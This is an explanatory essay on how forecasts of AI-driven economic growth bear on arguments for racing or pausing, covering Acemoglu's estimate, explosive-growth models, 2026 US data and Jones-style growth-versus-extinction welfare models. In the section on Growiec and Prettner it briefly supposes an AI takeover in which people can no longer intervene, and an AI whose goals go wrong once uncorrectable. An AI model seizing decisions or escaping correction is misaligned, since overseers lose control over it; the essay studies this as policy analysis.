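# How assumptions about AI's economic impact shape arguments for racing or pausing

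## Low-growth and explosive-growth forecasts of AI, and the four claims they support

Forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up economic growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, expects AI to raise productivity by less than one percent in total over ten years. Other researchers think AI could push the growth of world output above 30 percent a year, roughly ten times today's rate. Many arguments about AI policy start from one forecast or the other. Some people want their country or company to race for the most capable systems. Others want a pause (a halt to improving the most capable models), pacing (slowing the improvement without stopping it), safety regulation, or an international agreement. The appeal of each option depends partly on how much output people expect AI to add, and how soon.

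The low-growth view is that AI will raise output by a few percent at most over a decade. Explosive growth means that world output grows by more than about 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a stricter definition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They require world output in a year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a fast recovery from a crash doesn't count.

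An economy that grows 2.5 percent a year doubles in 28 years and is 28 percent larger after a decade. At 30 percent a year, it doubles in 2.6 years and is almost fourteen times its original size after a decade. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts average US growth since 1947 at about 3 percent a year, with productivity growing at about 2 percent.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low forecast comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It concerns total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined and the usual measure of technical progress. Acemoglu treats the economy as a long list of tasks and asks how much cheaper AI will make some of them. To get from tasks to the whole economy he uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about small improvements: if an activity makes up 5 percent of GDP and its cost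 falls by 10 percent, productivity in the whole economy rises by 5 percent of 10 percent, or 0.5 percent. For AI this becomes

$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.66 percent over ten years.

Acemoglu calculates each of the two inputs by multiplying two numbers. He assumes that current AI could do or help with about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and that firms will find it profitable to use AI in about 23 percent of those within the decade. That comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks, by value. For the cost saving, he starts from experiments in which AI tools cut the labour cost of tasks such as writing and customer support by about 27 percent on average. Labour accounts for a little over half of total cost, so the saving on the whole task is about 14.4 percent.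 Acemoglu thinks 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate to about 0.53 percent. He estimates that GDP will rise somewhat more than productivity, by roughly 1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, because firms also invest in new equipment.

Critics dispute both inputs because the experiments used chatbots from 2023 or earlier and the 23 percent figure depends on what it cost to automate visual tasks at that time. Alex Arnon and Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, start from a larger share of the economy. According to ICLE's *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), they conclude that AI could affect roughly 10 percent of current US GDP in the short run and 15 percent after about two decades. A table from the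 investment firm Apollo (2026) lists their forecast as a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055. That is more than double Acemoglu's figure but still well within the low-growth view.

The inputs would have to change a great deal before the formula stopped supporting the low-growth view. If firms used AI in all of the exposed tasks, the formula would give 2.9 percent. If AI instead affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the gain would be 25 percent over ten years, or about 2.3 percent a year, which would be a historic boom but far short of explosive growth. Even the most extreme inputs, with every task done at no cost, give a gain of 100 percent, or about 7 percent a year for a decade. (Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, so that last number is not a forecast.) The formula has a ceiling because it describes a one-time improvement in a fixed list of tasks. It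 leaves out the possibility that higher output could pay for more AI, or that AI could speed up the discovery of new technology.

That omission is the main complaint in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Acemoglu set faster research aside as unlikely to matter much within ten years. The essay replies that even a mild change, such as more fields of science relying on heavy computing, could double the rate of productivity growth, and that a paper cannot claim to cover AI's effect on the whole economy if it leaves out the most important channels. The objection is stronger now that there is some evidence of faster research. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI tools already appear to speed up research and development, citing the recent use of AI on the Navier–Stokes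 problem in mathematics, protein research with the AlphaFold system, and AI coding tools in AI research itself. Acemoglu's caution is easier to defend on the question of how much of this will reach measured productivity by the early 2030s.

### Why output accelerates once capital can replace labour

The case for explosive growth begins with the channel that Acemoglu's formula lacks. Economists often describe an economy with a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs. A standard one is

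$$Y = A\,K^{0.3}\,L^{0.7}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings, computers), $L$ is labour and $A$ is total factor productivity. If a country doubles its capital and keeps the same workforce, output rises by only 23 percent, because each worker can make use of only so many machines. Another 23 percent takes another doubling, which costs twice as much as the one before. Investment alone therefore runs out of force. Richer countries do not respond by having more children, so $L$ does not grow with output either, and long-run growth depends on how fast researchers can raise $A$.

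Now suppose AI systems can do any job a person can. $L$ then counts both people and AI systems, and firms can increase it by buying computers. If they double both capital and labour, output doubles and pays for twice as much new capital and labour, so growth no longer slows as the economy gets larger. AI systems can also do research, so part of the extra output goes into raising $A$. Output then more than doubles when capital and labour double, which economists call increasing returns to scale. Each round of investment leads to a proportionally larger one, so the growth rate rises.

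The obvious worry is that new ideas get harder to find, and Erdil and Besiroglu build it into the model. They fold AI workers into the capital stock and write $Y = A K^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly output responds to all the inputs that money can buy. If $\beta$ is 1, a doubling of those inputs doubles output. Productivity rises with spending on research, but at a diminishing rate, and the ratio $\lambda/\phi$ measures how well research pays in the long run. Growth accelerates if

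$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi} + \beta > 1$$

For the US economy they take $\lambda/\phi \approx 0.32$ from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With that value, a lasting doubling of research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. The condition then holds whenever $\beta$ is above 0.68, so there is room for quite strong diminishing returns in ordinary production as well. Output follows

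$$\frac{dY}{dt} \propto Y^{c}, \qquad c > 1$$

Output would grow exponentially at a constant rate if $c$ were 1. If $c$ is 1.25, for example, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about a fifth.

Accelerating growth could still be slow for a long time, so the same authors add a calculation of the level. They switch off technical progress altogether and ask how cheap an AI worker must be for growth to exceed 30 percent a year just because firms keep building more of them. With $s$ for the share of output that the economy saves and invests, the cost per AI worker must be below

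$$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7} \ \text{dollars}$$

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the actual cost from the 2023 price of AI hardware and a rough figure for the computing done by a human brain, $10^{15}$ operations per second. This gives about 15,000 dollars per AI worker, and the condition then holds if the economy saves at least 20 percent of its output, a normal rate for Western countries in the past. If each AI worker cost 150,000 dollars, the economy would have to save everything it produced. The whole calculation depends on the assumption that the software is as efficient as the brain and can do all of an average worker's job.

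Explosive growth can also happen without lasting feedback. If firms automate a large share of all tasks within a few years, output jumps to a higher level, and growth is very fast during the jump.

The modern form of the argument goes back to Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson pointed to the acceleration of world growth over 10,000 years. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent looks absurd only if judged by the last 150 years alone, when income per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2 percent a year. A simple curve through the long-run data reaches infinite output in 2047, though Davidson did not treat that date as a forecast and noted that the early data are poor. He used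 the pattern to support an explanation. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Around 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, which broke this feedback loop, and growth settled at a constant rate. On this account, AI systems that can replace people in production and research would restore the loop, with additional computers taking the role of additional people.

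Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He gave it a probability of about 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, who themselves put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The same models that allow for explosive growth also imply that growth will decline if AI does not replace researchers and population growth slows as the United Nations projects. Davidson considered stagnation highly plausible too.

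Most economists were far more sceptical of explosive growth in the survey that Davidson cites. The mean forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, and every expert thought it 90 percent likely that the average would stay below 5 percent. Davidson gives reasons to discount these forecasts. The respondents did not specialise in such long forecasts and rated their expertise at 6 out of 10. They saw growth data for the twentieth century only, and no question mentioned advanced AI or explosive growth.

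### Objections to explosive growth

The objection with the most support among economists concerns bottleneck tasks. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2018 that an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow slowly if the few remaining tasks are essential and hard to improve. Suppose output needs ten tasks in equal amounts, each occupying a tenth of the workforce, and AI takes over nine of them at no cost. All the workers move to the tenth task, and output rises tenfold, then stops growing until somebody automates that task too. Whether this counts as explosive depends on timing. A tenfold rise over ten years is growth of 26 percent a year; over thirty years it is 8 percent. So someone who accepts the bottleneck argument can still expect an enormous change, and the dispute is over which tasks will be hard to automate and for how long. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people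 who cite bottlenecks, or scarce inputs such as land and energy, seldom work out how much growth these would still allow. That complaint is fair, but it does not show that the bottlenecks are weak, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge when they advise against high confidence in their own estimate.

The condition above already includes diminishing returns to research, which weakens them as an objection. They become a serious objection when inputs are also scarce. If land, energy or raw materials hold $\beta$ below 0.68, research with the returns Bloom and colleagues measured cannot make up the difference, and growth does not accelerate. The 0.32 estimate is for human researchers in one country, and nobody knows whether it would hold for a vastly larger number of AI researchers.

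Regulation could also prevent explosive growth by limiting the development of AI or its use in fields such as medicine and law. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this but think it would take lasting global coordination. The incentives to go ahead would be strong, and the cost of training AI to a given level keeps falling, so governments might have to control many scattered developers, which may not be feasible. The growth forecast therefore depends partly on a forecast of policy. Someone who expects governments to restrain AI should expect less growth from it, so it is circular to use a forecast of explosive growth as proof that restraint must fail.

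Among the objections to the models themselves, Davidson lists their implausible implication that output becomes infinite in finite time, and the absence so far of explosive growth in any part of the economy. The first is less serious, because physical limits would eventually end the acceleration and the argument only requires growth to reach 30 percent before then. The second is harder to answer, because it means the forecast relies on models used far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

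### US growth in 2026

US economic growth averaged about 2.2 percent over the four quarters ending in the third quarter of 2026, which is below the postwar average, although the latest quarter was much faster. In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the national accounts, put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from its first estimate of 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending, software, and business investment driven by the construction of AI data centres. A single quarter is a poor guide to the trend, since growth was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and 2.2 percent in the second.

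AI can raise GDP in two largely separate ways. First, companies spend money on data centres, chips and power stations, and this spending counts as output in the year it happens, even if the AI never raises productivity. Second, workers and firms that use AI may produce more with the same effort. Only this productivity gain is relevant to the two forecasts.

The AI boom is large, but most of the equipment comes from abroad. Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports a first estimate that investment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in information-processing equipment and 9.6 percent in software. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 840 billion dollars a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Because GDP measures what a country produces, the accounts add an imported chip under investment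 and subtract it under imports. Menzie Chinn's figures in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) show that the two entries were about equal in the third quarter, so computers and software made hardly any direct net contribution to GDP.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to simulate what the economy would look like without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, and imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that. In the simulation, the spending raised GDP by about 0.3 percent in total since mid-2024, or about 0.6 percent with the accompanying rise in share prices included. If spending holds at the level it was due to reach by the end of 2026, GDP at the end of 2028 will be about 0.45 percent higher than it would have been without the boom. If spending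 keeps growing by half a percent of GDP each year, GDP will be about 0.7 percent higher. The model is roughly symmetric, so an abrupt end to the boom and to the stock gains would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the following year.

Another Federal Reserve estimate looks much bigger. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a calculation by three Fed economists that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2026, a third of the total. Part of the gap comes from the units, because a contribution of 0.73 point at an annual rate adds less than 0.2 percent to the level of GDP in one quarter. The economists also counted software and power infrastructure, which Furman left out. And they added up entries in the national accounts, whereas Furman's simulation allows for the boom raising interest rates, which discourages house-building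 and other investment. His method is better for estimating how much poorer the country would be without the boom, although he warns that it is only one model.

Productivity figures are harder to interpret. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), published before GDP was revised upward, reported that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the increase over the full year as 2.1 percent, which is almost exactly the postwar average and an improvement only on the weak years before the pandemic. In EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity*, the economist Chad Syverson describes a rise in the trend from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year. He doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because it began when AI investment was still very small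 and coincided with a burst of new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. But he says AI may be contributing by now, and is a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts. Carollo and colleagues similarly conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. They still think AI's effects will likely be large and persistent eventually.

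These figures are for labour productivity, whereas Acemoglu's forecast is for total factor productivity. RAND, a US research organisation, divides growth in labour productivity into three parts: a better-qualified workforce, more capital per worker, and total factor productivity as the remainder. A construction boom can raise output per hour simply by giving workers more equipment. Fortune (2026) reported in May that labour productivity and total factor productivity were moving in opposite directions.

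If AI caused all of the improvement that Syverson describes and the improvement lasted ten years, output per hour would end about 7 percent higher than on the old trend. Acemoglu's estimate would then be far too low, but growth would still be nowhere near explosive. Current figures cannot settle the larger dispute, because the models of explosive growth assume that AI can do most or all of the work that people do, and both sides expect slow growth before then. Stronger evidence would be a rise in total factor productivity that continued after the construction boom ended, or a sharp fall in the number of tasks for which firms still need people.

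### Hazard rates, state risk and transition risk

Arguments for racing or pausing depend on danger as well as output, and above all on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Economists who study this risk use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year, a world that has survived to the start of a year has a 0.2 percent chance of suffering a catastrophe before the year ends.

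State risk is danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. Nuclear war is an example, since every year with the weapons in place adds to the danger. Transition risk is danger that comes from each step to a more advanced technology, however fast it happens. The first use of a new kind of AI system might carry this kind of risk, and it would be the same whether the system arrived in 2030 or 2050.

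Whether delay reduces danger depends on how much risk builds up during the wait (the state risk) and on what people do with the time. Suppose that today's technology carries a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year, that the step to a much more advanced AI carries a one-time risk of 10 percent, and that the world is safe afterwards. If people take the step after 10 years, the state risk adds up to 2 percent and the total risk is 11.8 percent. If they wait 30 years, the state risk grows to 5.8 percent and the total to 15.2 percent. But if they use the extra 20 years for safety research that cuts the risk of the step to 5 percent, the total is 10.5 percent. With these numbers, waiting 30 years is safer than waiting 10 if the research brings the risk of the step below about 6.3 percent.

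Growth forecasts affect this calculation by changing how many years the world spends at each level of technology. If AI speeds up technical progress, the world spends fewer years at each level, and the steps between levels come sooner.

### The four claims

Writers on AI policy use the two forecasts to support four claims, and each claim looks different depending on the forecast behind it.

One of the four claims is that a race for advanced AI must be won. The argument depends on how much a lead is worth, where a lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present level of AI. If two economies follow the same path two years apart, at 2.5 percent annual growth the follower's output is 95 percent of the leader's. At 30 percent growth it is 59 percent, and the absolute gap widens every year. Advocates of racing infer that a short lead could become a decisive strategic advantage,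 large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. On the low-growth view, a two-year lead is worth little in economic terms, and the case for racing has to rest on other grounds, such as military uses of AI that do not show up in GDP.

Another claim is that delaying AI harms people, who lose income, health or life because its benefits arrive later. If Acemoglu is right, postponing the entire ten-year gain by one year would lose at most about 0.66 percent of one year's output. If AI would instead raise annual growth from 2.5 to 30 percent, output after a one-year delay would be about 21 percent lower than without the delay, for as long as the fast growth continued. Those who stress these losses usually also count the people who would die of diseases that a faster-growing world would have learned to cure. Opponents answer that the benefits would still arrive after a delay, whereas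 the harm from AI might be permanent.

People also use the forecasts to argue that safety regulation is worth its cost, which is mainly the output a country loses when rules slow the development or use of AI. If growth is low, that loss is small, so even a modest reduction in danger could justify the rules, though many who forecast low growth also expect the danger to be modest. If growth is explosive, the loss is very large. Supporters of regulation reply that systems able to replace all human labour could also do far more damage, so safety would be more valuable too. Slow diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through firms and public services, would also give regulators time to learn from small accidents.

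The last claim is that international coordination is possible. States tend to keep an agreement when they would gain little by breaking it, or when they fear what would happen if everyone did. If growth is low, a state would gain little by cheating. If growth is explosive, a state that secretly continued while others stopped could overtake them within a few years, and the strong incentives that Erdil and Besiroglu describe would work against any treaty. Those who think a treaty is possible even then argue that a government that fears AI could destroy its own country has a reason to stop, regardless of what its rivals would earn.

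## Jones's model of how much extinction risk growth is worth

In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. He is answering people who call themselves pro-technology but make an exception only for AI. Barnett expects AI that can substitute for human labour to raise growth tenfold or more. Nearly all innovation and improvement in living standards would then come from AI, so halting AI would amount to halting technology in general.

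Jones's comparison of growth with extinction risk depends on AI causing explosive growth. By Acemoglu's estimates, AI would add only about a twentieth as much to GDP over a decade as ordinary growth does. If that forecast is right, a government could stop AI entirely for ten years and still keep almost all other progress.

The comparison also overstates what a pause would stop. Existing AI models would stay in use if work on improving the most capable ones halted, so a closer parallel is a freeze on generator design while cities kept installing generators of existing designs. One commenter on the essay predicts that growth would still exceed 5 percent a year if AI's general abilities stopped improving at their 2027 level, because firms would keep adapting AI to robots and other uses. Barnett doubts this because many pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which robot training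 also needs. The disagreement matters most for long pauses, because ten years of 5 percent growth make an economy 63 percent larger, compared with 28 percent at the usual rate.

### The cost of a one-year delay

Under Acemoglu's forecast, a one-year delay lowers output by 0.066 percent in each of ten years. For the United States, that totals about 220 billion dollars, roughly a quarter of what companies there now spend on data centres in a year.

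The 21 percent loss under explosive growth comes from one year at 2.5 percent in place of one at 30 percent. After $t$ years the delayed economy's size relative to one without the delay is

$$\frac{1.025 \times 1.30^{\,t-1}}{1.30^{\,t}} = \frac{1.025}{1.30} \approx 0.79$$

Over the first ten years, the losses total nearly twelve times today's annual output, which is about 1,800 times the loss on the low-growth view.

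The delay would feel less bad than that figure suggests. The delayed economy reaches the same levels of output about eleven months later. By the end of the decade, both economies are more than ten times as large as today's, and people that rich might not care much about another 21 percent. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much extra consumption is worth to people who already have a lot, and on how much danger the delay would avoid.

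### When to switch the AI off

Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist, built a model to compare the benefits of AI-driven growth with the risk of extinction. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks under what conditions society should continue or stop rapid AI progress. His worked examples appear in the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

Imagine that society can switch on a powerful AI and leave it running for $T$ years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate $g$, and there is a hazard rate $\delta$ of human extinction. Then society switches it off, and consumption stays at the level it has reached. To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at the start. Consumption is then $c = c_0 e^{gT}$, the probability of survival is $e^{-\delta T}$, and expected welfare is

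$$e^{-\delta T} \cdot \frac{N}{\rho} \cdot u\!\left(c_0 e^{gT}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $\rho$ is the rate at which the decision-maker discounts future welfare, and $u(c)$ is utility, the welfare a person gets from a year of consumption $c$. The model sets the utility of being dead to zero.

Running the AI a little longer costs a $\delta$ chance of losing everything and raises consumption by a fraction $g$. Society should go on until the two balance:

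$$\delta \, u(c) = g \, c \, u'(c)$$

where $u'(c)$ is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Rearranging gives the rule

$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The quantity $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes it to be about 6 for the United States, because typical estimates value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about 10 million dollars, or 250,000 dollars a year, and average consumption is about 40,000 dollars a year. Population and the discount rate cancel out, since a larger or longer future multiplies the gain and the loss equally.

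So the AI is worth switching on only if $g/\delta$ is above 6. As people get richer, $v$ rises, because more goods add less to their lives and they would lose more by dying. Society switches the AI off when $v$ reaches $g/\delta$.

How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If $\gamma$ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

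In the main example, growth is 10 percent a year and the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, so $g/\delta$ is 10. With log utility and today's consumption set at 1, the value of life is $v = 6 + \ln c$. It reaches 10 when $\ln c$ is 4, which means consumption has risen 55-fold. For comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At 10 percent growth, a 55-fold rise takes 40 years, and the probability of extinction in that time is $1 - e^{-0.4}$, or 33 percent.

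With $\gamma = 2$, the value of life is $v = 7c - 1$, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's level. Society runs the AI for four and a half years and accepts a total risk of about 4 percent. With $\gamma = 3$, it stops after 2.4 years with a risk of about 2 percent. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2 percent a year, $g/\delta$ falls to 5 and society should never switch it on under any of these utility functions. Jones says he made up both risk figures. He concludes that the answer changes a lot within a range of risks that nobody can rule out.

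How much risk is worth accepting also depends on how much a person consumes. With $\gamma = 2$, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times theirs. If $g/\delta$ is 5, the poorer person gains from running the AI and the average American doesn't. If it is 10, the average American gains too, but the richer person doesn't. Poor countries might therefore reasonably want to go faster than rich ones, even if everybody agreed about the danger.

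### The same model with low growth

Growth enters the rule only through the ratio $g/\delta$. The total risk that society accepts is

$$1 - \left(\frac{c^*}{c_0}\right)^{-\delta/g}$$

where $c^*$ is consumption when the AI goes off, and $c^*$ itself depends on nothing but the ratio and the utility function. Dividing growth and danger by ten leaves both results unchanged and makes everything take ten times as long. In the table below, the first two rows are Jones's cases and the others follow from his formulas.

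| Growth from AI, per year | Extinction risk, per year | $g/\delta$ | Log utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 40 years, 55 times the consumption, 33% total risk | 4.5 years, 1.57 times, 4.4% |
| 10% | 2% | 5 | never | never |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 400 years, 55 times, 33% | 45 years, 1.57 times, 4.4% |
| 30% | 1% | 30 | 80 years, 26 billion times, 55% | 5 years, 4.4 times, 4.8% |
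| 0.066% | 0.02% | 3.3 | never | never |

A forecast of low growth is therefore not an argument for either going ahead or stopping. If AI adds 0.066 percent a year, as Acemoglu's estimate implies, society should run it only if the extinction risk is below 0.011 percent a year, about one in 9,000. Many people who forecast low growth think the risk is far smaller than that, so they can consistently favour going ahead. If AI adds 30 percent a year, the limit is 5 percent a year, or one in 20.

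Growth and extinction risk probably rise together. Jones observes that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the same situation in which it could greatly raise living standards. Suppose someone first expects AI to bring 0.066 percent growth and a 0.01 percent risk, then comes to expect 30 percent growth and a 5 percent risk. The ratio of growth to risk falls only from 6.6 to 6, so this person goes from barely in favour to indifferent despite the enormous change in forecast. Anyone who uses explosive growth to argue against a pause has to explain why the risk would not rise in proportion.

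At a fixed yearly risk, faster growth raises the acceptable total risk by less than one might expect. In the table, tripling growth from 10 to 30 percent at a 1 percent yearly risk raises the acceptable total from 33 to 55 percent with log utility, but only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent with $\gamma = 2$. With $\gamma = 2$, the acceptable total never exceeds about 5.4 percent, however fast growth is relative to the risk. The 55 percent result also depends on a 26-billion-fold rise in consumption, which is hard to take seriously as a description of anyone's life.

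### Infinite growth and longer lives

That ceiling is low because utility is bounded, with a maximum not far above today's level. When $\gamma$ is 2, utility is $7 - 1/c$, which is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite consumption. Unlimited wealth would thus raise utility by one sixth, while extinction would remove all of it. Under log utility, which has no upper bound, infinite wealth would be infinitely good.

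Jones uses a second model to test the extreme case. Society either adopts the AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction at the start, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, growth is either 10 percent or infinite, and mortality either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest one-time risk at which adoption is worthwhile.

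| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite growth | Infinite growth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With $\gamma = 2$, going from 10 percent growth to infinite growth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, to a limit of 7 percent. Infinite growth would immediately raise utility from 6 units to its upper bound of 7. If the alternative were permanent stagnation, that gain would justify a risk of one seventh, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth would eventually take people towards the same bound, which at these values halves the advantage of reaching it at once.

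By the same formula, growth of 30 percent would justify an extinction risk of 6.3 percent. If AI instead gave consumption a one-time boost of 0.66 percent, the justified risk would be about 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. The growth forecast therefore matters a great deal below 10 percent and hardly at all above it. With exactly log utility, infinite growth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and it is one reason to prefer a bounded utility function.

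Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, because they are the same kind of good as survival and do not lose value as people get richer. Jones discounts the future by 2 percent a year, half of which is the chance of dying. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5 percent, which raises the value of a constant stream of welfare from 50 years' worth to about 67. A planner would accept up to a 25 percent chance of extinction for that gain, since a 75 percent chance of 67 years' worth equals about 50. The few points above 25 in the table come from extra consumption.

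This weakens the link between growth and the case for speed. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent, the acceptable risk with $\gamma = 2$ would still be about 26 percent, compared with 29 percent if growth also rose to 10 percent. Nearly all the tolerance for risk therefore depends on a medical forecast. Jones thinks an AI that could raise growth to 10 percent would surely also find ways to reduce mortality. That is plausible, but doubling life expectancy is a much more specific prediction. Someone who expects little growth could accept a large risk for the sake of medicine, and someone who expects explosive growth could accept very little because they doubt that AI will slow ageing.

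### A stricter estimate

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Jakub Growiec of the Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business repeat the exercise with different assumptions. They compare growth of 1.75 percent without an AI takeover to growth of up to 40 percent after one, where a takeover means that AI makes the important decisions and people can no longer intervene. They think explosive growth requires a takeover, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. This is a strong assumption. If people could keep control and still have, say, 10 percent growth, the choice would be much less stark.

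With 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and risk aversion of 1.5, they find that society should accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. With log utility the limit is about 45 percent, and with risk aversion of 2 it is about 0.001 percent. They agree with Jones that the shape of the utility function determines the answer. Once utility is bounded, they find that growth has a modest effect on the limit. At risk aversion of 1.5, raising growth from 5 to 40 percent raises the limit from 0.11 to 0.30 percent.

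Growiec and Prettner's limit at risk aversion of 2 is thousands of times lower than Jones's, mostly because they assume people have much more to lose. Jones fits his utility function to the observed value of life. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at risk aversion of 1.5, and about 47,000 years at 2. People who valued their lives that highly would rarely take even small risks such as crossing a road. If a year of life is instead worth 6 years of consumption and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the limit at risk aversion of 1.5 rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

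Their paper is more useful on the timing of the danger. Jones's second model has a single moment of risk, after which everyone is safe. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI whose goals are good at first but go wrong later, when people can no longer correct them. If extinction were certain to follow a takeover, society should go ahead only if it came at least 196 years later. If the danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, society should never go ahead. Both results rely on the inflated value of life. Even without it, surviving the arrival of advanced AI would not make people safe if growth itself kept adding to the danger.

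### Pauses that buy safety

Neither of Jones's models allows society to wait and make the AI safer. He acknowledges this, and notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further and only then apply his calculations. (In 2025 he published a separate estimate of how much spending on safety would be justified.)

His second model can still measure the welfare lost by waiting. If $\gamma = 2$ and AI would raise growth to 30 percent with no effect on mortality, a one-year delay reduces welfare as much as a 0.25 percentage point rise in extinction risk. The delay is therefore worthwhile if safety work during that year lowers the risk by more than one in 400. If AI would also halve mortality, the required reduction is about 0.7 points. With log utility and no change in mortality, it is about 1.3 points. On Acemoglu's growth forecast, a reduction of 0.002 points, or one in 50,000,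 is enough. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 1,800 in lost output, but with $\gamma = 2$ they differ by a factor of only about 125 in the safety gain needed to justify the delay, because most of the lost output would have gone to people who were already very rich.

Tom Houlden examined pauses directly in an essay for effective altruists, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024). He first changed Jones's model so that the economy still grows 2 percent a year when the AI is off. In the case closest to Jones's 40-year example, with almost logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. Jones's simple model had made AI look better than it should because the only alternative was no growth.

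Houlden then considered a six-month pause before switching on an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk. He assumed that the pause would cut the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare only when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. The gain was as high as 3.27 percent of the value of the whole future, while other cases showed a loss of around 0.4 percent. Jones's second model favors pauses more when utility is bounded. In that model, a half-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts risk by more than about 0.13 percentage points, and cutting a one-time risk of 5 percent by a tenth would lower it by 0.5 points. The set-ups differ, since Houlden's AI runs for a limited time and its danger is spread over those years, and he warns readers not to take his figures too literally.

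Houlden's last exercise let society choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. The original results showed pauses of 5 and 13 years in some cases and no pause in most of the others. In August 2025, Houlden announced an error in the code. The program had searched for the best option near its starting point and could miss a better one further away. This error is serious here because a short pause can be worse than none even when a long one is better than both. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the first version missed. He left the old table in the essay, but its many zero-length pauses are not evidence that pausing is useless.

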